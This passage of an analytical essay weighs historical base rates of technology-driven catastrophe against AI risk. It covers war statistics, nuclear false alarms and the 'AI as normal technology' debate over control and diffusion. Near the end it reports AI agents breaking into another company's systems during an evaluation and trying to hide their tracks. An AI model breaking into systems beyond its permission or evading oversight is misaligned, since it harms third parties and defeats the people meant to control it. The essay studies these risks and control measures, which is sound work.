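Nine of the eleven events in the table killed less than 2% of the people then alive, so modest changes to the death tolls would change which events are included. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a middle estimate of 15.4 million deaths for the First World War, about 0.9% of the people then alive, which would remove the war from the table. The Chinese famine of 1959–61 is not in the table, but it would be if its toll were well above 30 million, as some historians estimate.

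### Scoring the 24 technologies

Under the strict rule, a technology counts if it was a necessary cause, meaning that one of these events would have killed less than 1% of the world's people without it. Under the loose rule, it counts if it was an amplifier and probably increased the deaths by at least a tenth.

Both rules need a limit, because no army or famine of this size could have existed without farming, and a railway wagon needs wheels and iron. Each harm therefore counts only toward the most specific entry on Lipsey's list. Harm from a locomotive counts toward the railway, not the steam engine, and harm from a tank counts toward the motor vehicle, not the internal combustion engine.

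| Technology | Event | Necessary cause | Amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-masted sailing ship | Smallpox in Mexico, which arrived on Spanish ships | Yes | Yes |
| Factory system | First World War: guns and shells | Yes | Yes |
| Railway | First World War: armies of millions | Yes | Yes |
| Iron steamship | Spanish flu, which travelled on troopships | No | Yes |
| Motor vehicle | Second World War: tanks and lorries | No | Yes |
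| Mass production | Second World War: weapons | No | Yes |
| The other 18 | None that clearly qualifies | No | No |

These are rough judgements, since nobody has measured how much each technology contributed. Influenza would probably have crossed the oceans even on slower ships. Starvation, massacre and siege caused many of the deaths in the Second World War, so that war would probably have passed 1% even with far fewer tanks. A more generous count could include electricity, because armies used radio, and the aeroplane, although bombing caused only a small share of the 70 million deaths. Printing does not count, because deaths in the Thirty Years' War were probably too spread out to reach 1% in any ten years.

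Most environmental harm also falls short of the threshold. Lead from all sources and heat from all causes each kill fewer than ten million people a decade. Fossil-fuel pollution reaches the threshold only under the highest published estimate, about 87 million deaths a decade. Accepting that estimate would add electricity to the count, because power stations burn coal. Factories, trains, steamships and motor vehicles also pollute, but they are already counted.

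When k of the n technologies score, the Jeffreys formula becomes (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). With all 24 technologies, the results are:

| What counts | k | Estimate for the next technology |
|---|---|---|
| Causing an existential catastrophe | 0 | 2% |
| Being a necessary cause of a mass-casualty event | 3 | 14% |
| Amplifying a mass-casualty event | 6 | 26% |
| Amplifying one, with pollution included | 7 | 30% |

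The last three figures estimate the chance that a new general-purpose technology will at some point contribute to mass death. For extinction or disempowerment, the count is still zero and the formula still gives 2%. Anyone quoting 26% as the historical chance of an AI catastrophe would need to explain that "catastrophe" here includes making a war somewhat worse.

Even the strict rule is less strict than it looks. The First World War is only about 10% over the threshold, so any technology responsible for a tenth of its deaths counts as "necessary". On Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, the war falls below the threshold, and the railway and the factory system would have to qualify through the Second World War, where the case for them is weaker. If they failed, only the sailing ship would be left, and the risk estimate would be 6%. Even that figure depends on the death toll from smallpox in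 Mexico, where nobody had counted the population.

The loose rule is flawed in a different way because its count partly measures how common a technology was and how long people had been using it. If a mass-casualty event has a 2% chance of happening each year, a technology used for a century has an 87% chance of being in use during at least one. Armies use whatever the economy uses, so a widespread technology will usually play some part in a great war. The six amplifiers also share only four events, which makes them much weaker evidence than six independent cases.

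### Extending the line to extinction

Steinhardt finds that, among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, those that killed ten times as large a share of people were about ten times as rare. Events at the 1% level have a 2% chance of occurring each year, so events at the 10% level should have a 0.2% chance each year, or about 5% over 25 years.

He stops at 10%. Extending the same line to 100% gives a rate of 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century. (The match with the 2% in the table above is a coincidence, because that figure is a chance per technology.) The extension is unsound, so the result is not a reliable base rate for human extinction.

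The data end long before 100%. The worst event on the full list, the Black Death, killed about 27% of humanity, and no event since 1500 that lasted less than ten years has killed more than 3.1%. The line already fails for smaller events. It predicts that events killing 0.1% should occur at a rate of 20% a year, while Steinhardt counts 8%, either because records of smaller events are incomplete or because the true relationship is a curve. Since the line fails just below its range, it may also fail above it.

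The causes of these events also tend to weaken before they kill everyone. A famine eases when there are fewer people to feed, and an epidemic slows when fewer people are left to infect. Armies stop fighting when they can no longer recruit or supply themselves. The last 10% of humanity, scattered over islands and mountains, would be harder to kill than the first 10%.

The 2% figure also fits badly with how long humans have survived. At that rate, the chance of lasting the 100 centuries since farming began would be about 13%, and the chance of lasting the 2,000 centuries our species has existed would be far below one in a quadrillion. The rate may have risen recently because weapons have improved, but then the evidence for the risk is what people know about the weapons, and the line fitted to old famines and plagues adds very little.

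### The size of wars

Statisticians who study only wars find that frequency falls even more slowly as deaths rise. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson's claims that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars break out at random at a constant average rate. He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measured by battle deaths. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, reports that both claims fit the data. Above about 7,000 deaths, the chance that a war kills more than x people is proportional to x^−0.53, so raising x tenfold makes such a war only about 3.4 times as rare.

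In Clauset's model, the chance of at least one war in a century with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43%. The model includes no special cause for the World Wars, because a process with such extreme variation will occasionally produce wars that large. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead*. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war* quotes him as saying that the deadliest wars are "a lot more ordinary than we would think".

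The relative peace since 1945 is only weak evidence against this, because it could be luck. Between 1823 and 1939, a war with more than 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average, compared with every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and about 62% of them contained a stretch at least that long and that peaceful. He calculates that the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from luck. His results don't show that the peace is luck, because 95 wars are too few to detect a moderate improvement. The conclusions in a University of Oslo blog post, based on the same data, are partly different.

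Cirillo and Taleb went back much further, using 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. The largest are so much bigger than the rest that a standard statistical fit implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. But the plain average of past wars is probably too low a forecast, because the worst possible wars are rare enough to be missing from the sample.

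They solved the problem in three steps:

1. They rescaled each toll to today's population and transformed it so that the upper limit moved to infinity. Leaving out a small lower cut-off, a toll of y in a world of H people becomes −H log(1 − y/H). A war that killed 1% of people is almost unchanged by this, one that killed half of them counts as 69%, and one that killed 99% counts as 460%.
2. They fitted a standard distribution for extreme events to the transformed tolls, which have no upper limit.
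3. They converted the fitted distribution back to real deaths and calculated its average.

For wars that killed at least 145,000 people in today's terms, the estimated average was about 37 million deaths, roughly twice the plain average of 18 million. The ratio ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 depending on the cut-off. The data showed no trend in the frequency of large wars. Conflicts with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one was very little evidence that they had become rarer.

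The same correction matters for scoring technologies. The next technology may contribute to a war far larger than any in the table, and a record of only 24 technologies could have missed the worst outcomes by chance.

That does not justify extending the curves to extinction. Braumoeller's fitted curve gives any new war a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing eight billion battle deaths. With a new war every two years, that comes to about 1.5% a century, close to the 2% from Steinhardt's line. The agreement is weak support because both estimates extend a curve far past its data. Other curves, such as the lognormal, fit the sizes of wars about as well and have thinner tails.

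Clauset's own, milder extrapolation is that if war continues as it has since 1823, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he warned that nobody should use such figures as predictions. He also inferred from them that the rules of conflict must have changed before the nineteenth century, because a rate that high should have produced a gigantic war earlier in history, and none occurred.

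In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly death counts from wars between 1946 and 2008 to show that large wars usually become large by escalating, and seldom by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In each further year of fighting, there is about a 10% chance that the deaths will roughly double and a 1% chance that they will rise tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, but wars between states show no such tendency. The researchers suggest that this is because states can raise more money and conscripts, and can draw in allies. The evidence on wars between states is thin, since the yearly data include only 22 of them.

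If that is right, technologies that help a state mobilise matter especially after a war has begun. From 1914, for example, railways let governments replace their losses for four years.

### Whether technology was a culprit

Steinhardt draws a more reassuring conclusion from his list, writing that technology "does not seem to be a direct culprit in most human catastrophes". He allows that a large nuclear war would be an exception. He also argues that the mere presence of technology cannot put us far above the base rate, since people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe as he defines it. (He nevertheless expects AI to raise the rate.)

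The claim about most catastrophes holds up well. Six of the eleven events since 1500 were famines, which mostly began with drought or flood and grew worse through bad government. The historian Mike Davis has argued that railways and telegraphs deepened the Indian famine of 1876 because merchants used them to move grain out of hungry districts to places where it sold for more. But the economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson later found that once railways reached an Indian district, poor rains there killed far fewer people.

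The stronger claim, that no technology has caused a catastrophe, depends on how Steinhardt sorted the events. He considered lists of technological disasters, which cover accidents such as explosions and dam failures, but left them out because their death tolls were much smaller. Events in which factory-made shells killed millions were listed as wars, so a technology could hardly count as the cause of a catastrophe, whatever it had contributed.

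His own remarks suggest otherwise. He stresses that many catastrophes have several causes, noting that the Black Death followed changes in climate and years of hunger. He concludes that people should address more distant causes as well as immediate ones. Railways in 1914 and the ships that reached Mexico were both more distant causes. It would be consistent to count them as contributors, as the loose rule does, without blaming them.

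Clauset's work provides better evidence for Steinhardt's view. Between 1823 and 2003, armies adopted railways, steamships, motor vehicles, aeroplanes and computers, yet the record of wars fits a model in which their rate and the distribution of their sizes stayed constant. If each technology had made wars much deadlier, the later wars should be visibly larger. Clauset calls this stability a mystery and offers no explanation.

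Other changes, including alliances, trade and the spread of democracy, may have cancelled a real amplification effect, or 95 wars may be too few to show it. While explaining to Nautilus why he had left out civilian deaths, Clauset said he did not know whether today's technology would have made the wars of the 1800s bigger or smaller. His data make it hard to believe that every new general-purpose technology multiplied the deaths from war several times over, but there could still have been a smaller effect, or a large effect in a few wars such as the First World War.

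A fair count would also credit technologies with the disasters they prevented. Steinhardt's list of 85 disasters has nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second half, and he thinks better food production and storage are a plausible reason. Fertiliser factories, lorries and refrigerators belong to the same family of inventions as the weapons. The scoring table counts technologies that contributed to harm, so it leaves out any famines they prevented.

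### Nuclear weapons and false alarms

Nuclear weapons are not on Lipsey's list, but several technologies on it made them possible. American engineers enriched uranium in factories that ran on electricity, aeroplanes dropped the first bombs, and computers helped design later ones. If household refrigerators count as products of electricity, there is a similar case for counting nuclear weapons.

Including the harm from nuclear weapons does not change the record so far. The two bombs of August 1945 killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people, less than 0.01% of humanity. Judged only by deaths, nuclear weapons would rank as safer than lorries. They may have saved lives by making governments afraid to fight, which would help explain the calm since 1945. But a full nuclear war could kill so many more people that even a small yearly chance of one could outweigh that benefit, and we cannot tell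 from past deaths how large that chance was.

Computers entered this history as parts of the systems that watched for a nuclear attack. Three false alarms are especially well known:

- **9 November 1979.** Screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Simulated data for an exercise had got into the live warning computer. Fighters took off before officers confirmed that satellites and radars showed no missiles.
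- **3 June 1980.** American displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Engineers traced the fault to a failed chip in a communications computer.
- **26 September 1983.** A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

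The first two alarms came from the computers themselves, and in the third, software accepted a bad sensor reading. None of the alarms killed anyone, so the computer scores zero under either rule.

There is a good case for counting near misses anyway. Air safety investigators study planes that almost collide because collisions are too rare to learn from, and nuclear wars are rarer still. In a record of outcomes alone, a year with a near miss also looks the same as a year without one. If Petrov had believed the false warning on his screen and Soviet leaders had launched their missiles, historians would list the computer as a necessary cause of the worst event in history, even though the technology would have been no more dangerous than it was.

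A near miss should clearly count for less than a full catastrophe. Counting the computer as having caused one existential catastrophe would triple the estimate for the next technology, from 2% to 6%, because of something that did not happen. It is fairer to score a near miss by the chance that it would have led to war. Suppose that each of the three alarms had a 10% chance of doing so. Suppose also, far too pessimistically, that a nuclear war would certainly have been existential. The chance of at least one such war was then 27%, and adding 0.27 to the count raises the estimate from 2% to about 3%. With a 1% chance for each alarm, the estimate barely changes, but nobody knows the actual chances.

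Critics of counting near misses also argue that every near miss is a success. Officers in 1979 and 1980 compared the screens with other sensors, as their procedures required, and stood the forces down. A warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will produce false alarms, and a long list of them with no war could mean that the safeguards work. The length of the list also depends on what governments disclose, and historians know more about American alarms than about Soviet or Chinese ones.

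The Jeffreys formula gives this argument some support. With three near misses and no war, it gives a chance of 0.5/4, or 12.5%, that a near miss leads to war. With thirty, the chance is 0.5/31, or 1.6%. Multiplying the chance by the number of near misses gives the expected number of wars, 0.375 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. Finding 27 more near misses therefore hardly changes the estimated danger, because each one looks less likely to have ended in war.

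The details of each near miss therefore matter more than the count. The 1979 and 1980 alarms are fairly weak evidence of danger, because independent sensors contradicted them within minutes. The 1983 alarm is more worrying, because Soviet ground radar could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack until the missiles were much closer, relations with the United States were at their worst in years, and the first judgement fell to one officer. But his superiors might also have doubted the warning and would have had other information to weigh, so even this case does not show that war was likely.

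## The normal-technology view and its critics

A count of past catastrophes does not explain why there were so few. Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation that they think will also hold for AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that, like electricity or the internet, people can and should keep under control. On this normal-technology view, AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, so people and institutions will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor present it as an alternative to picturing AI as a separate species that could become superintelligent.

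Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also deny, as in their 2024 objection to risk estimates, that AI risk has a useful reference class. Their view is therefore different from the argument from base rates, and it doesn't support a figure such as the 2% that the Jeffreys formula gives for 24 technologies. A claim about the median is also compatible with a high risk of catastrophe, since humanity survives in the median outcome even on Alexander's estimate of a 33% chance of extinction. The case for a low risk has to rest on their arguments about how technologies spread, how people control them and how societies recover from harm.

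### The stages between invention and impact

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Fast progress at one stage does not necessarily speed up the next. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide adoption in two, making four stages, and give an example of each. The last column of the table draws on the essays.

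| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Development of products | An AI code editor | Knowledge that organisations never wrote down, and the cost of errors in real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to change habits and learn a tool's risks |
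| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to laws and organisations that need many people to cooperate |

The main historical example for the normal-technology view is electricity. Productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, partly because factory owners had to change their layouts, hiring and training. Self-driving cars are a modern counterpart. Developers improved the software in a loop, because better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades, since each round could expand only as far as safety allowed. By contrast, the program AlphaZero, which improved by playing against itself, took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human.

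In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduce their thesis to the causal claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. On this view, every stage before widespread use gives people a chance to notice problems and respond.

Slow diffusion is only part of the reason past technologies did not do more harm. Leaded petrol and CFCs also spread over decades, but the extra time did little good while nobody was measuring the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem with social media. It is easy to trace a crash to a faulty vehicle but very hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm, and regulators have been slow to act on social media. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

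### Whether AI is spreading slowly

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expect much faster change. Their reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), begins with diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as scoring someone's risk of committing a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that fear of errors slows adoption wherever errors could do serious harm.

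Alexander and his colleagues answer that hospitals and courts are the most cautious users, and that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. They point to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which spent hours in 2025 calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its developer soon restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. They also cite surveys in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, 62% of programmers used it for help with coding, and 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week.

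Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a product overnight, but its effects depend on how much they use it and for what. The two sides rely on different figures for the same groups.

| Group | Sign of fast adoption | Sign of limited use |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, August 2024 | 40% used generative AI | AI accounted for 0.5–3.5% of work hours |
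| Doctors | 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, in one study | About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023 |
| ChatGPT users | 100 million in about two months | Under 1% used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release |

Both columns can be right, at least for the adults. Generative AI reached people faster than personal computers, which only 20% of Americans had taken up after three years, though a PC cost far more to try. But averaged over all workers, use at work comes to between 12 and 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The figures for doctors are harder to reconcile because the two surveys asked different questions.

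These surveys date from 2024 and 2025, and people almost certainly use AI more now. They also count individuals, so they cannot show whether firms have reorganised their work around AI, which was the slow step in the adoption of electricity. The economic evidence from 2026 still favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Thompson found in May that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable.

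Alexander and his colleagues have a better argument than the surveys. They argue that average adoption hardly matters because the most important users in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and already do so. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them. Evidence from hospitals and factories is a poor guide to how fast these users will adopt AI.

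### Speed limits and self-improvement

The AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so nothing about the task itself requires two decades. Its members think computers took longer because they learned less from each example, and they see no reason why future systems shouldn't match or surpass people at this. A reader of their post objected that a learner driver may be connecting new controls to abilities that evolution had already supplied, in which case the comparison shows little about learning from few examples. Either way, the history of self-driving cars is a single case that doesn't determine how quickly AI will master other tasks.

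The largest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Alexander and his colleagues expected it to begin within two to ten years of 2025 and to produce systems capable enough to overcome most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An AI company with such a system could, for example, use it to influence officials and reduce bureaucracy.

In a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the bottlenecks lie outside the technology, so a better design cannot remove them. A drug trial takes time no matter how clever its designer is. They said they barely discussed self-improvement for this reason, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it.

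The position has since become more conditional. Their original essay says that the argument for slow impact applies even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the condition excludes from the framework one of the main ways AI might differ from past technologies.

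### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety depends more on control than on slow adoption. Control means limiting and checking an AI system from outside, whereas alignment means changing the system itself, usually through further training, so that it is less likely to cause harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they argue that it becomes dangerous only if it also gains power, meaning the ability to change the world around it. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit its power.

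Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their proposed control methods from older fields. In cybersecurity, the rule of least privilege gives a program access only to the files and tools it needs. Engineers use circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Software designers make actions reversible. A simple, reliable AI system can also monitor a more capable one. They do not want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They also expect market forces to favour control, since businesses have little use for a system that makes costly mistakes.

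Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2025 guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That confidence depends on their forecast that AI will not be much more capable than people using AI. They offer two predictions as tests of this forecast. They expect trained people, perhaps in teams and with simple tools, to do about as well as AI at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They also expect trained people to do about as well as AI at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly.

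Alexander and his colleagues see no reason why the limit should fall at the level of today's best people. Someone writing in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the limit of forecasting, and Tetlock's superforecasters later surpassed them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander has misread them. They think human ability grows with people's tools, including AI, rather than being fixed by biology, so better AI often makes people more capable too. That answer is reasonable when people are choosing how to use AI, but it is less helpful when they are trying to control an AI system, because they would then need to trust the same technology to help them.

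The AI Futures Project accepts control as a way to gain time while AI is close to human level. For more capable systems, its members argue that nobody can rely on outside checks alone against an adversary far more capable than the people doing the checking. They cite a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop ordinary criminals but nothing will stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. They also compare the problem to that of spy agencies, which have excellent security procedures but still need to know that their own staff are not working for the enemy.

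This reply is convincing if such a system arrives, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it will. Much of the disagreement about safety is therefore about how capable AI will become. The history of electricity doesn't settle that question, because electrical machines were never better than their operators at finding ways around restrictions.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison for accidents in the ordinary use of AI is nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, which writers on AI risk often use. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but they did not race to run unsafe reactors, because the country with the reactor would suffer most from an accident. Fear of accidents caused a backlash that held the industry back in many countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless use of AI to hurt mainly the country that allows it, so they think governments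 have little reason to compete by relaxing their rules.

Companies have a reason to neglect safety when other people bear the costs of their accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation as industries where firms competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the costs. They think self-driving car companies already bear the costs of neglecting safety. Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

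One weakness of the comparison with reactors is that software accidents need not stay local. On 2 November 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to measure the size of the computer network that became the internet. A bug made it overwhelm the machines it reached, and within hours it had infected some 6,000 machines, about 10% of the network, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Almost all the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with Morris.

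The 2025 essay's other weakness is that it excludes military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a real concern that needs separate analysis. In the recount of the record, most of the technologies that amplified a mass-casualty event did so by equipping or moving armies, so the essay leaves out the most important route to harm. The AI Futures Project adds that armed forces depend on civilian AI companies, so a government might, for military reasons, refuse to regulate those companies.

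### Thompson's split verdict

Thompson's May 2026 essay divides the normal-technology view in two. He thinks much of the evidence fits the view, and he lists ways in which earlier technologies were just as disruptive. They created bubbles and monopolies, destroyed some jobs and created others, and went through a dangerous period before regulators caught up. They also set off contests between attack and defence, such as locks against lockpicks, which reached a new balance without destroying the world.

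Thompson is not similarly reassured about safety. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise him, he thinks AI is abnormal because it gains abilities that even its developers did not foresee, including some useful for hacking and biological attacks. This could justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling a dangerous product. His position is consistent, since the 2025 guide itself says that one can accept the economic argument without the safety one.

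They answered him that month in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* It makes explicit that their two claims rest on different arguments. Slow diffusion supports the claim about jobs but not the claim about safety from misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Safety from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society withstands the attacks that succeed.

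In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said more loosely that bottlenecks would spread AI's impacts, "both good and bad", over decades. The written distinction is better, because slow adoption, such as the decades factories took to electrify, does not protect against a person who needs only one working copy of a program.

Attackers can also use less reliable tools than employers can, because they can try again after a failure. Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?* reports the journalist John Burn-Murdoch's observation that AI could be dangerous if it succeeded at hacking tasks about half the time, but would have to be right almost always to replace a worker. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Slow job losses are therefore weak evidence that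 misuse will also arrive slowly.

### Worms, encryption and dynamite

Narayanan and Kapoor again rely on history to argue that societies can absorb new means of attack. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars in damage. For a while attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, fixing flaws faster and paying people to report them, and governments did not restrict computers. Defenders also gained from fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, which find flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone can download fuzzers, but defenders could use them better because they had deeper access to their own systems.

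This is their best example, though the defences came after the damage. Experts founded the first Computer Emergency Response Team after the Morris worm. Before that, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which also published the essay on the worm, a few people who happened to know each other's phone numbers rescued the network. A society can learn from attacks only if it survives the first one. The worms caused losses of money and time, and a society can recover from many such losses.

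Restrictions on a technology can backfire, as they did with encryption. The American government limited exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and policy changes eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects people, so its history is a weaker guide to tools that mainly help attackers.

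Dynamite is evidence in the other direction. Terrorists used it widely, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that their attacks helped bring about the FBI's expanding surveillance. They include it as a case where the public accepted more government power in response to a technology. Past safety may also have depended on the limited number of people one bomber could kill with dynamite, a limit set by chemistry rather than by society's resilience.

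### Restriction and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal law-making. They think preventing the spread of powerful AI would be highly extraordinary by this standard. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had enormous costs, but were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep powerful AI from attackers, a government would need ever stricter controls on research and publication.

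Proponents of the normal-technology view prefer to protect the potential targets of attacks. Governments could help hospitals, schools and power grid operators find their own weaknesses, and screen synthetic biology orders. A biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so screening would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

The argument against restriction uncomfortably implies that dangerous AI would be more like Bostrom's hypothetical easy-to-build nuclear bomb than a real one.

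Societies dealt with leaded petrol and CFCs by removing the products rather than adapting to them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call the early American ban on CFC aerosols a mild intervention, because it used ordinary legal powers and restricted the companies whose products caused the harm. They also accept that precaution is sometimes justified. Still, these cases are stronger evidence for their claim that normal policymaking can handle dangerous technology than for a preference for resilience over bans.

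Resilience also takes work that governments have largely not done. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government does poorly, and that the government's efforts so far have been underwhelming. They think this explains the appeal of a single order aimed at AI companies. Past resilience is not evidence of future safety unless someone does this work again.

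### Speculative risks and the missing reference class

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true value is zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider nuclear war speculative, because its probability reflects how unpredictable events are. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against people's intentions, the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

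Alexander and his colleagues answer that the distinction fails even for nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Unknown facts, such as whether a particular leader plans an invasion, could also decide whether one happens. To illustrate Alexander's point that uncertainty does not imply safety, they cite Cowen, who described two groups in March 2020. "Base-raters" doubted that the new coronavirus would be very bad because the world usually changes slowly, while "growthers" extrapolated from its spread. Cowen was unsure who was right but leaned towards worry, and the growthers proved right.

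One pandemic does not show that alarm is usually justified, and Alexander and his colleagues mention the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. Narayanan and Kapoor have declined to answer the reply point by point, saying that it mostly does not address their argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition identifies a real difference, but it supports a lower estimate rather than no estimate, as in the earlier calculation that allowed for a catastrophe rate of exactly zero.

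"AI as Normal Technology" denies that AI risk has a reference class but compares AI with electricity throughout. These positions are compatible. Adoption depends on people and organisations, which behave much as they did a century ago, so electricity is some evidence about how fast AI will spread. It is much weaker evidence about whether people can control a system more capable than any they have built. A reader can therefore accept the comparison for the economy without accepting it for catastrophe, as Thompson's verdict illustrates.

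### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), which lists what they think they got wrong. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, before wide release, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

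The admission about development and testing matters most for their theory. If serious harm can happen before a product exists, the long path from invention to adoption gives less protection than the 2025 guide claimed. The admission also moves them closer to Alexander and his colleagues, who had argued that AI companies were among the users to watch.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also become less confident about control. In 2025 they thought it needed no scientific breakthroughs, but they now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for research on new methods, usable tools and organisational changes that ensure people adopt them. They remain cautiously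 optimistic that control can keep pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents misbehaved publicly while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. Steamboats and aviation became safer in the same way, through accidents small enough to learn from. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can only cite misbehaviour they detected, which leaves out any agent that hid its tracks well. Narayanan and Kapoor say it remains open whether companies will change their behaviour in response, and they treat that as a test of how useful their framework is.

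## Whether past technologies were safe because they had no goals

Steamboats, dynamos and dynamite did nothing until somebody used them. Critics of the argument from past technologies think the record is safe because people kept control of machines, which had no aims that could conflict with their owners'. They conclude that the record is poor evidence about AI systems that do have aims.

### Goals, independence and adaptation

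The objection runs together three properties that past technologies mostly lacked, and each adds to risk in its own way.

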